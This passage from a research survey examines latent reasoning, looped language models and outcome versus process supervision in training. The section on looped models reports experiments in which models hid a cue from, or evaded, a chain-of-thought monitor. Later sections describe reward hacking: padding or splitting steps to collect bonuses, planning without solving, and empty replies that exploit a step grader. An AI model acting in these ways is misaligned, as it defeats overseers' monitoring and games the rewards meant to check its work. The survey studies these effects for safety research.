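Bush and colleagues next tested whether the plans improved with more computation. They made the player stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions became steadily more accurate over those ticks. In some games, the drawn paths first took an obvious but blocked route, then changed to a longer one that worked.

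Accuracy here means agreement with what the player later did, so this could show the network settling on a decision without improving it. Evidence from training helps address that problem. The researchers tested saved copies of the network from the first 50 million moves of training and counted how many more puzzles each could solve when given extra time equal to five moves. The copies with more accurate probes gained more from the extra time.

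Finally, Bush and colleagues changed the plans. A probe learns a direction in the activations for each of its predictions, such as "the player will step here from the left" or "the player will never step here". Adding that direction to the activations at a square should insert the prediction into the plan. Each test puzzle had a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the "never" direction along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then took the long route to solve the puzzle, and how often it did so when random directions of similar size were added instead.

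| Layer changed | Player's route, learned directions | Player's route, random | Box's route, learned directions | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The intervention marked only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to complete the rest and still solve the puzzle. This would be hard to explain if the probes had merely found a by-product of the decision. The evidence is weaker for boxes in the first layer. Random directions also succeeded surprisingly often, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can sometimes divert the player. Their results varied widely between the five sets tried.

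### Does the network search from both ends?

In Bush and colleagues' examples, several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard algorithm that looks for a route from both ends until the two halves meet. It can be much faster than searching from one end. With three choices at every square and a ten-step route, a one-way search could check about 59,000 (3¹⁰) sequences, while two five-step searches would check 243 (3⁵) each.

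The resemblance fits the finding that these networks can rival programs with built-in forward search, but it does not establish that the network runs the algorithm. The evidence is a set of pictures, and the researchers did not trace how the weights extend a path, compare two candidates or detect that the halves have met. The architecture also favours this pattern because its layers mainly combine information from neighbouring squares, so information about a box or a target naturally spreads outwards.

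The planning carried over to puzzles unlike those in training, including some with extra boxes and some with walls that appeared or disappeared during play. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in another kind of network and in a network that played a small version of Pac-Man. All of these tests used grid games, so it is unclear whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment without such a convenient layout.

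The Sokoban network is unusually clean evidence for the effect of reward. It learned only from playing, so its planning cannot be left over from imitating people. By contrast, the controllers that Kobayashi and colleagues trained on activations drew on structure that a model had already learned from experts. Language models also start with structure learned from people, in their case from a far larger body of text, which makes it harder to tell what the reward contributed.

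### Hidden vectors in a language model

Huginn-3.5B is a language model that does its intermediate work in hidden vectors. It starts with random noise and passes it, together with the question, through the same block of layers repeatedly, 32 times by default. Each pass is called a *latent thought*. A small decoder then turns the final vectors into text. Different starting noise can lead to a different answer, much as it can change the movement a diffusion policy produces.

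In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) compared latent thoughts that led to right answers with those that led to wrong ones. On sample problems, the paths of the successful thoughts lay close together and converged, while those of the unsuccessful thoughts were more scattered. The difference was small in the first few passes and grew later.

They then trained a classifier on the thoughts. For every training question, they sampled five attempts and labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, without labelling individual thoughts as good or bad. They measured the classifier's performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct attempt higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored close to 1.0 on SVAMP, a set of grade-school maths problems, and about 0.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

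The classifier could achieve these figures by recognising easy questions rather than good thinking. If the model nearly always solves one question and nearly always fails another, the classifier can score highly just by telling the two questions apart.

The second half of the study helps to separate these explanations. Du and colleagues used the classifier to choose among several attempts at the same question. If r is the score of an attempt and $r_{\max}$ the highest score in the sample, they accept the attempt with probability

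$$\phi = e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}.$$

An attempt that scores 0.3 below the best has a 5% chance of acceptance when β = 0.1 and a 37% chance when β = 0.3. A very small β amounts to always taking the top attempt, which is risky when the classifier makes mistakes. The accepted attempts follow the same formula as the best policy in the derivation of DPO, but the model's weights don't change, so the outcome labels select among computations that the model can already perform.

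| Benchmark | One attempt | Best method without the classifier | Selection with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 32.6% | 34.2% | 38.5% |
| GSM-Symbolic (maths) | 26.5% | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| SVAMP (maths) | 51.7% | 52.4% | 53.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 50.0% | 50.7% | 51.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 27.8% | 28.8% | 29.9% |

Selection helped on all five benchmarks, so the classifier detects something about individual attempts. On SVAMP, however, selection added only 2.1 percentage points, even though the classifier's ROC-AUC was nearly perfect. It should have added much more if many questions had a mix of correct and incorrect attempts. The attempts at most questions were therefore probably all correct or all incorrect, and much of the classifier's apparent skill may have come from telling these two kinds of questions apart.

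Du and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary language models by treating the activations in successive layers as a chain of thoughts. With 20 attempts per question, the method raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on SVAMP from 47.3% to 77.6%, compared with 59.8% for taking the most common answer. Ordinary models probably vary more between attempts, which gives the classifier more to choose from.

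Activations can thus contain a usable sign of whether the result will be right, even in models not trained to provide one. Building useful latent reasoning from outcome labels is a separate problem. In the small models described in the first section, latent reasoning trained only on outcomes did little better than answering directly. The Sokoban network succeeded with similar feedback, but it had only one game to learn, an enormous amount of practice and a memory laid out like the board.

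### More passes through the same layers

Other models combine repeated passes with ordinary written reasoning. A looped language model runs each token through its whole stack of layers several times before writing the next one. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B-Thinking uses its 48 layers four times per token, for a total of 192 layers of computation. Interest in the design has grown since reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model (mentioned in draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*).

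The worry is that extra passes let a model silently do computation it would otherwise have to write down. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested this by running two Ouro models with four, six and eight passes, keeping the weights fixed so that only the amount of hidden computation changed.

In five of the eight tasks, the prompt presented the correct answer as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition that should affect the answer. A second model then read the written reasoning and judged whether it revealed that the first model had used this cue. Some prompts told the first model to hide the cue, either by not mentioning it or by evading a monitor that would look for it.

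The scoring adjusts for questions the model may solve without the cue. Suppose the model gets 40% right without the cue and 80% right with it. At least half of its successes with the cue are due to the cue, so a good monitor should flag at least half of them. If the monitor flags 30%, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Scores above 100% count as 100%.

With instructions not to mention the cue, the scores of the 1.4-billion-parameter model fell on three tasks:

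| Task with the answer as a guess | Four passes | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The instructions to evade a monitor produced similar declines. On the other five tasks, scores based on the written reasoning stayed roughly level. Neither accuracy nor the length of the text fully explained the declines. In some examples, the model had openly relied on the user's guess, but with more passes it treated the guess as a way to check its work or left it out.

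This is weaker evidence for silent reasoning than it may seem. Accuracy stayed about the same on most tasks, so there is little sign that the extra passes did much more useful computation. They may have made the model better at following the instruction to hide the cue. Eight passes is also twice the default for these models, and the logic task had only 50 questions.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no systematic difference. The models also differed in training data, which could have hidden a modest effect. Still, a looped design alone does not seem to make written reasoning uninformative.

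### How much comes from pretraining?

Every large language model first learns to predict text, and that stage can also teach it to calculate without writing. One indication is that this ability has been growing for years. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without any written reasoning. Models such as GPT-5.5 succeed half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The question length that models can handle at that success rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

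In 2019, nobody was yet training large language models to reason by rewarding their answers, so such training cannot have started the trend. The time horizon with written reasoning grew at a similar rate until GPT-4 and about twice as fast afterwards. This fits the view that rewarding answers has since brought larger gains through written reasoning than through unwritten computation, although better tools and longer outputs may explain part of the difference.

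In OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle, Wang, Low and colleagues looked at the stages of training more directly. They linked unwritten reasoning to better text prediction before reinforcement learning, and control over written reasoning to reinforcement learning itself. Some architecture changes also improved unwritten reasoning, and training on model-generated text could also increase control over written reasoning. They measured text prediction by perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

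On this evidence, pretraining supplies most of the capacity for unwritten reasoning, and training on results has more effect on the written text. But Yu and colleagues found that models trained to answer directly did better on some tasks than models trained to reason first, so rewards can also improve unwritten computation. The link with perplexity is also a correlation, and models that predict text better tend to be larger and newer.

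The effect on control is less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that control over written reasoning fell quickly with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Both results can be true, because different kinds of post-training may have opposite effects, but together they show that more reinforcement learning does not always mean more control.

Both abilities matter because monitors often rely on written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

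### Where the computation is cheapest

An outcome reward doesn't depend on where a computation happens. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reinforcement learning treats written reasoning much like activations, since it optimises both only for their contribution to a rewarded answer. A model that gets 80% of its answers right earns the same average reward whether it writes out the working or does the same calculation in its layers.

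The method a model learns can depend on what it could do before training. A model that already does long division well in written steps will probably get better at doing it that way, while one that can nearly do it in a single forward pass may learn to do it without writing any steps.

A length penalty can lead training to favour answers without written working. Suppose a model gets 80% right with 1,000 tokens of working and 75% right without any. Training on correctness alone favours the working by five points. A penalty of 0.0001 per token reduces the average reward with working from 0.80 to 0.70, below the 0.75 for answering directly. Training with this penalty therefore makes the model less accurate and hides its reasoning.

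Architecture can also change how much a model needs to write. Suppose a calculation takes 960 operations that must happen in order, with each using one layer. A 48-layer model would have to spread it over at least 20 tokens, because each token allows only 48 operations in a row. Looping the layers four times per token would reduce the minimum to five tokens, and looping them eight times would reduce it to three. Real networks don't use their layers this efficiently, but more depth per token does reduce the need to write.

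Developers can also move work the other way, from internal computation into written reasoning. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor. But the developer has to pay for the additional tokens, and a reward for correct answers is no higher when the model is easier to monitor.

The Ouro experiment varied the number of passes only after training, so it could not show whether outcome rewards would move reasoning out of the text when extra passes take little compute. A direct test would use outcome rewards to train copies of the same looped model, each with a different number of passes, and compare what they write. Researchers have only recently begun to study how looped models change during this stage of training.

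## Can a learner tell from results alone which steps were good?

No training method can extract more information from a set of results than the results contain. We can ask how much a record of trajectories and final scores reveals about the individual steps without considering how training changes the reasoning.

### Why one verdict seems so poor

Labeling each of 20 steps right or wrong provides up to 20 bits of information, while a single verdict on the whole solution provides at most one. There are about a million ways to mark 20 steps right or wrong, and a failed result may rule out only the one where every step is right. Outcome supervision therefore seems to need far more data than step-by-step labeling.

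The total score from one trajectory doesn't show which steps were good, but if the same situations recur, a learner can compare trajectories. Suppose a robot has to pass through a doorway. It can approach by route A or B and leave by route C or D, and its score is the sum of the scores for the two halves. The robot sees only the totals: 5 for A then C, 7 for A then D, and 6 for B then C. So B is better than A by 1, D is better than C by 2, and B then D, which the robot has never tried, should score 8. The robot can't tell from the totals whether A is worth 1 and C is worth 4, or A is worth 2 and C is worth 3, but the best route is the same either way.

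### What good coverage makes possible

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved a general version of this. The learner has n trajectories of T steps each, collected by an older policy, and sees only each trajectory's total reward. It picks the candidate step-reward function whose sums best fit the recorded totals. It can then fill in the missing step rewards and use any training method that needs them.

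The estimates also have to work for a new policy π, which may behave differently from the old one. Let J(π) be the new policy's true average total and Ĵ(π) the average that the estimated rewards predict. If totals lie between 0 and 1 and the true reward function is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

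N is the number of candidate functions, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". For a given accuracy, the number of trajectories, n, must grow in proportion to T³, so a task twice as long needs eight times as many if C stays the same.

C measures how well the old data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio, over all steps t, states s and actions a, between how often the new policy and the old one take that action in that state:

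$$C = \max_{t,s,a}\ \frac{d^{\pi}_t(s,a)}{d^{\text{old}}_t(s,a)}.$$

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices at each, and the state is just the step number. The old policy chooses at random, and the new one always takes the first option. The old policy makes each of the new policy's choices half the time, so C is 2, but it follows the new policy's whole trajectory only about once in a million attempts. A naive analysis would use the whole-trajectory ratio of about a million, but the theorem depends only on C.

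Learners with step rewards also require a number of trajectories that grows in proportion to C in the worst case, so they need good coverage too. Jia and colleagues therefore conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from powers of T.

### From whole trajectories to single steps

The main obstacle in the proof is that errors can cancel. The estimated rewards might be 0.5 too high early on and 0.5 too low later, so that the totals are right on all the old trajectories. A new policy could then combine the steps differently and get a total that is badly wrong. The proof rules this out in four steps:

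1. In a Markov process, what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the system got there. The old data therefore mix the different ways into a state with the different ways out, as at the doorway.
2. If the error varied between the ways in, the error in the totals would vary too, because the variances of the two independent parts add up. When the totals are accurate, the error before the state must be nearly the same for every way in, and the error after it nearly the same for every way out.
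3. Any states where this fails must be rare in the old data, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often.
4. Most of the new policy's trajectories therefore pass only through states where the errors are fixed in this way. The errors cancel there too, even if no old trajectory took the same path.

If f(τ) is the error in the estimated total for trajectory τ, the result is, apart from logarithmic factors,

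$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big] \;\lesssim\; T^3\, C\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

The same argument works for trajectory preferences, whether the trainer fits a reward model or uses DPO. The error bound depends on T and C in the same way but is multiplied by V·e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 at V = 1 and about 110,000 at V = 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge picks the better trajectory 99.3% of the time when its total reward is 5 points higher and 99.995% when it is 10 points higher, so comparisons provide little information about the size of a large difference.

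Jia and colleagues point out a serious limitation for language models in their analysis of DPO. A language model's state is all the text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same state. Coverage of states then becomes coverage of whole trajectories, and in the 20-step example, C rises from 2 to about a million. Step labels also suffer from poor coverage in the worst case, so the comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but neither guarantee is much use in practice. A model that treats two wordings of the same argument alike may do far better than this worst case.

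### The price of missing step rewards

Even with good coverage, the number of trajectories a learner needs can grow quickly with T. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) show that if each step's reward is between 0 and 1, a learner with only totals needs about T⁴C/ε² trajectories to get within ε of the best policy. They prove that no method can improve on the dependence on T and ε, apart from logarithmic factors. One of the four factors of T comes from having totals instead of step rewards. Their hardest case has a deterministic environment and only two actions, so this extra factor comes from adding up the rewards and not from learning how the environment works.

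The thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares the two kinds of labels for training verifiers, which are models that check solutions. It derives that the numbers of labelled examples needed with each kind differ by a factor of about n/ln n for chains of n non-redundant steps. For 20 steps, this factor is 6.7, the same as the ratio measured in the thesis.

A learner that collects its own data needs a similar amount of extra data if coverage is good. But Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, also found a two-step task where the gap is exponential. The reward in this task depends on d features in a simple way. The number of trials needed grows with d² if the learner sees the reward for each step, but exponentially with d if it sees only the total.

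### Advantages can serve as step rewards

If a trainer can restart a task from any point, it can estimate how good a step was by sampling continuations under some policy μ, as VinePPO does. Jia and colleagues asked which quantity the trainer should use as the reward for the step.

They prove that the advantage under μ works, even if μ is a poor policy. The reason is an identity known as the performance difference lemma:

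$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest reward, because J(μ) does not depend on π. If the estimates contain errors, the possible loss grows with the number of steps and as coverage worsens.

Judging a step by Q, the expected result after it, can fail. Suppose a safe method always earns 0.6, while a harder method earns 1 if the right second step follows and 0 otherwise. The existing policy μ uses the safe method and gets the second step wrong whenever it tries the harder one.

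| Choice | True reward | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe method | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Harder method, right second step | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 | −0.6 + 1.0 = 0.4 |

Q counts the safe method's expected reward twice, so a trainer that rewards steps by Q would choose the worse method. Advantages count only changes in expected reward, so the harder method's advantages add up to 0.4, exactly its improvement over μ. Jia and colleagues prove that using Q can lose at least a third of the maximum reward.

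A step with a positive advantage is useful to μ, but it may still be incorrect. In the marble problem, for instance, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but still gives the correct value, 1/4.

### When early errors leave no trace

Emadi (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Critical Horizon*. The paper analyzes how many final results a learner needs to tell whether one particular step was right, when everything after that step works the same way in either case.

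Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each later step has a 5% chance of switching it. A solution that is on track ten steps before the end succeeds 67% of the time, and one that is off track succeeds 33% of the time. Fifty steps before the end, the figures are 50.3% and 49.7%, because later mistakes and repairs almost erase the difference.

In general, let Δ² measure how different the solution's state is just after a right step and just after a wrong one. Let η, a number below 1, be the largest share of this difference that can survive each later step. In the example η is 0.9², or 0.81. If k steps remain, a test whose two error probabilities add up to at most ε needs at least

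$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{k}\,\Delta^2}$$

results, provided that η^k Δ² is no greater than 1. The number of results needed thus grows exponentially with the distance to the end. For a fixed number of results, the formula gives a critical horizon, beyond which the learner can't reliably judge a step. With a million results and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps for η = 0.9 and 32 for η = 0.7. A second million adds fewer than seven steps at η = 0.9.

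Labels at intermediate steps reduce how long a difference has to persist before it is checked. With a check at every k-th step, it has to persist for at most k steps. The table gives the bound for the step farthest from its next check in a 100-step solution, with η = 0.7, Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1.

| Where the checks are | Minimum number of trajectories |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | 25 quadrillion |
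| Every 50 steps | 450 million |
| Every 25 steps | 60,000 |
| Every 10 steps | 290 |

Evenly spaced checks work best if the signal fades at the same rate throughout. To keep the data requirement from growing exponentially, the number of checks has to grow almost in proportion to the task length T, at least as fast as T/log T. Each check also has to assess the whole solution so far. If it covered only the latest inference, a valid deduction from a false line could pass and the earlier error would be missed.

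In simulated chains with η = 0.7 and 1,000 results for each possibility, Emadi identified a step correctly 89% of the time when it was one step from the end, but did no better than chance from about 23 steps away. The formula predicts a limit of 26 steps. How fast the signal fades in real reasoning is unknown, because Emadi's tests on language-model solutions covered other predictions.

### Which assumptions separate the two results

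Emadi attributes the difference to coverage, which can grow exponentially when every step may fail. If a task succeeds only when all 20 steps are right, and the old policy gets each step right half the time, only about one trajectory in a million succeeds. The failures give almost no information about which steps were wrong. Ren and Xie prove that, for such all-or-nothing tasks, the number of trajectories a learner needs may grow as 2^T, even when C is constant.

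The problem remains even if the state is redefined to record whether every step so far has been right. Success then depends only on the final state, and the theorem of Jia and colleagues applies, but C becomes about a million because the old policy reaches a successful final state only once in a million attempts.

C depends heavily on the old policy's accuracy at each step. If the policy gets each step right 95% of the time, 36% of 20-step trajectories succeed, and C is only about 3. With the same accuracy over 100 steps, C is about 170, but raising the accuracy to 99% brings it back down to about 3.

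But coverage can't be the whole explanation. In the example where solutions switch on and off track, the old policy is on track at least half the time if it starts on track, so C stays near 2 at any length. The number of results in Emadi's bound still grows exponentially with length.

One reason is that this bound counts only final results, while the learner in the theorem also uses the states in between. If it can recognise when a solution is on track, it can learn from the last steps that such solutions succeed, and from earlier steps which choices keep a solution on track. By combining the two, it avoids having to trace a faint effect across 50 steps.

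The goals also differ. Jia and colleagues guarantee nearly the best reward, which doesn't require finding every mistake. A mistake 50 steps from the end makes a difference of about half a percentage point in the example, so a learner that misses it loses very little reward. The mistake may matter more once the later steps become reliable, but then it is also easier to detect. What the learner picks up near the end may also work for earlier steps, as in Ran-Milo and colleagues' chain task, but Emadi's bound doesn't account for this because it treats each step in isolation.

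The hard part with written reasoning is recognising when two differently worded solutions have reached the same state. A language model may be able to do this by reading them.

### A judge trained only on verdicts

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge solutions written by other models. The judge reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons in writing, then labels each step and finally the whole solution as right or wrong. It gets a reward of 1 if its label for the whole solution is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token, including those in the step labels, which nobody checks.

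They also derived a minimum for how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps. Let E be what the judge has computed from its input before it starts writing, Z its written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome and P_e the judge's error rate. With uncertainty H and information I measured in bits,

$$I(Z;Y\mid E)\ \ge\ H(D\mid E)\ -\ H_b(P_e)\ -\ H(D\mid Y,E).$$

H_b(p) is the uncertainty of an event with probability p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin.

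Suppose the judge cannot tell whether the solution is right before writing its reasoning, so it has 1 bit of uncertainty. If its verdicts afterwards are wrong 10% of the time, at most 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied at least 0.53 bits about the outcome. Suppose also that knowing all the true step labels would leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. Then at most 0.1 of those 0.53 bits can be unrelated to the step labels, so the reasoning contains at least 0.43 bits about them.

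This result is weaker than it may appear. Knowing that a solution contains a mistake somewhere already gives some information about its steps, and a judge could learn this by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. Locating the first error in a ten-step solution, or reporting that there is none, requires choosing among 11 possibilities, which can take up to 3.5 bits. The bound also applies only to the judge's reasoning, not to the step labels it writes afterwards. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the judge can locate errors.

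Fan and colleagues used 3,200 solutions with outcome labels and tested the judges on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The table shows average F1 scores, which combine performance on flawed and correct solutions.

| Judge | Training labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | No judge training | 63.8 |
| The same model with AutoPSV, an earlier method | 197,000 outcomes | 45.3 |
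| The same model with the new method | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | No judge training | 60.3 |
| The same model with the new method | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step labels made by models | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | No judge training | 87.9 |

A small model trained only on verdicts did better than a much larger one trained on step labels. Written reasoning seems to have been essential. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to give its labels without writing out its reasoning first, training raised its F1 by only 0.7 points, and its verdicts became less accurate.

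The judges' gains do not seem to come from being better at maths. The judge trained from Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 14 points on ProcessBench, while its AIME accuracy stayed at 53.3%. For comparison, Fan and colleagues trained another copy of the model to solve problems. Its AIME accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.8%, but its ProcessBench score fell by one point.

Two people also checked the Instruct judge's work on 60 solutions. The judge located the first error correctly in 47 and explained it correctly in 38.

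The method worked less well on agent tasks, where three models improved by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points at finding the first error. An agent can fail because it never ran a necessary search, even if every step it took was reasonable. The step labels then leave more uncertainty about the outcome, so the bound guarantees less.

Better verdicts don't always come with better step labels. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined. A version of the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both and then held steady. Fan and colleagues think the weaker Instruct model learned a shortcut to the verdict that didn't require checking each step carefully.

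## What changes when the reasoning itself is scored?

A judge that labels reasoning steps can also reward them. With good coverage, a learner can infer a lot from outcomes alone, but step rewards give it more direct information. They also let the model earn reward for how its reasoning looks to a grader, as well as for the answer it leads to.

### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school maths problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. One version of the model imitated human solutions, which counts as process supervision because every step has a target. Another wrote its own solutions and trained on those with the right answer. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among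 them. Human raters then checked the steps in a sample of solutions with right answers.

| Training | Method of choice | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
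| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on step scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as imitation, but more of its right answers came with faulty reasoning. One solution contained the phrase "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number of face masks.

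Uesato and colleagues concluded that sound steps require either process feedback or a reward model that mimics it. The table suggests that imitation accounted for most of the improvement in the steps, because rewarding answers and rewarding steps afterward led to about the same rate of faulty reasoning. The step figures are also noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

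The outcome reward model also learned to judge steps, although its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on MATH, a harder benchmark. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and a reward model trained on the step labels picked one, which was correct for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, this reward model scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

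The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, changing only the labels on the same solutions. The large reward model, rather than people, supplied these labels. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Lightman's group thinks Uesato's group saw little difference in final answers because it had far fewer step labels.

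However, Lightman and colleagues compared the reward models in this experiment by using their scores to choose solutions, not to train the model that wrote the solutions. In reinforcement learning, the scores do train that model, so it can learn to exploit any consistent mistake in the grading.

### Step scores in reinforcement learning

More recent experiments have used step scores to train the model itself. For the smallest model, the table shows accuracy on grade-school maths, taken from *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. For the others, it shows average accuracy on five harder maths benchmarks, taken from *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025).

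| Model | Answers only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 53.8% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Step rewards helped the smallest model most. A step earned a reward if its result matched a calculation in the reference solution. The last of those calculations usually gives the answer, so this reward included much of the information in an outcome reward.

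However, in a sample of 45 questions, 56% of that model's solutions were logically well formed before any training, compared with 40% after training on answers and 22% after training on steps. The abstract of *Reward Granularity in RLVR* says that step rewards make reasoning more valid, but these figures suggest the opposite. A mixture with 90% of the weight on steps gave the highest share, 60%, though the sample is too small to be conclusive.

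In the larger models, step rewards alone did about as well as answer rewards. Combining the two did better than either and needed answers for only a tenth of the problems. Most of the five-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from a single 40-question test, but the other two models also improved by about three to four points.

These results depended on how the trainer combined the step scores. The usual method adds up the scores from each step onward, which can give a wrong step positive credit, as in the marble problem. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, the wrong third step gets +0.1 before the trainer subtracts any baseline. Cheng and colleagues instead used the lowest score in the solution, so each step up to and including the worst one gets −0.6, and the last step gets 0.

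When the step scores were summed, training collapsed after 25 updates. The reward model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to mistakes in carrying it out, so the model learned to plan without solving the problem. When the lowest step score was used instead, training on steps alone lasted about ten times as long before it failed. The model then began to write replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. The reward model scored each step without information about whether anything would follow, so it didn't penalize these replies. The table doesn't show this collapse because Cheng and colleagues reported the best saved version of each model. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse.

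Another approach is to have a grader check every step but use only its final verdict as the reward. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way in *ScalePRM*, using a grader that explained its judgement of each step in writing. The model averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking answers against a key. With a grader that labelled the steps without explaining its labels, the average was 44.1%.

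This is still a single score for the whole solution, but it depends on the reasoning as well as the answer. Rahman and colleagues raised the score on three of the benchmarks further, from 41.1% to 44.0%, by withholding credit from any step whose label disagreed with the verdict. A solution that cancelled the sixes in 16/64 could then receive a positive verdict without training reinforcing that step.

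### Which step rewards leave the goal unchanged?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the trainer adds 0.1 for every step that looks plausible. A model can solve a problem in five steps and be right 90% of the time, for an average reward of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. It could also add ten steps that restate the question and earlier results. If the extra text lowers its accuracy to 80%, it still earns 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3. Even if the padding made every answer wrong, the model would earn 1.5, which is more than the 1.4 it gets for the five-step solution.

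A smaller bonus reduces the reward for each padded step but doesn't remove the incentive to pad. At 0.01 per step, the model needs more than ten extra steps to outweigh a loss of ten percentage points in accuracy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer trajectories or delay their end.

If the reward depends on the share of correct steps instead of their number, a model can raise it by splitting correct steps into smaller ones. If four steps in five are right, the share is 80%. Splitting those four steps into sixteen raises it to 94%, although the solution contains the same mistake. When Rahman and colleagues included the share in their reward, the model learned to break simple operations into many small steps. Under another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into one step.

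Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid such problems. They give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and reward a move from s to s′ with

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a trajectory of T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so almost everything cancels:

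$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the final state always has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's average return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. This is true even if the potential is a poor guide to progress. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee also holds if the potential changes during training.

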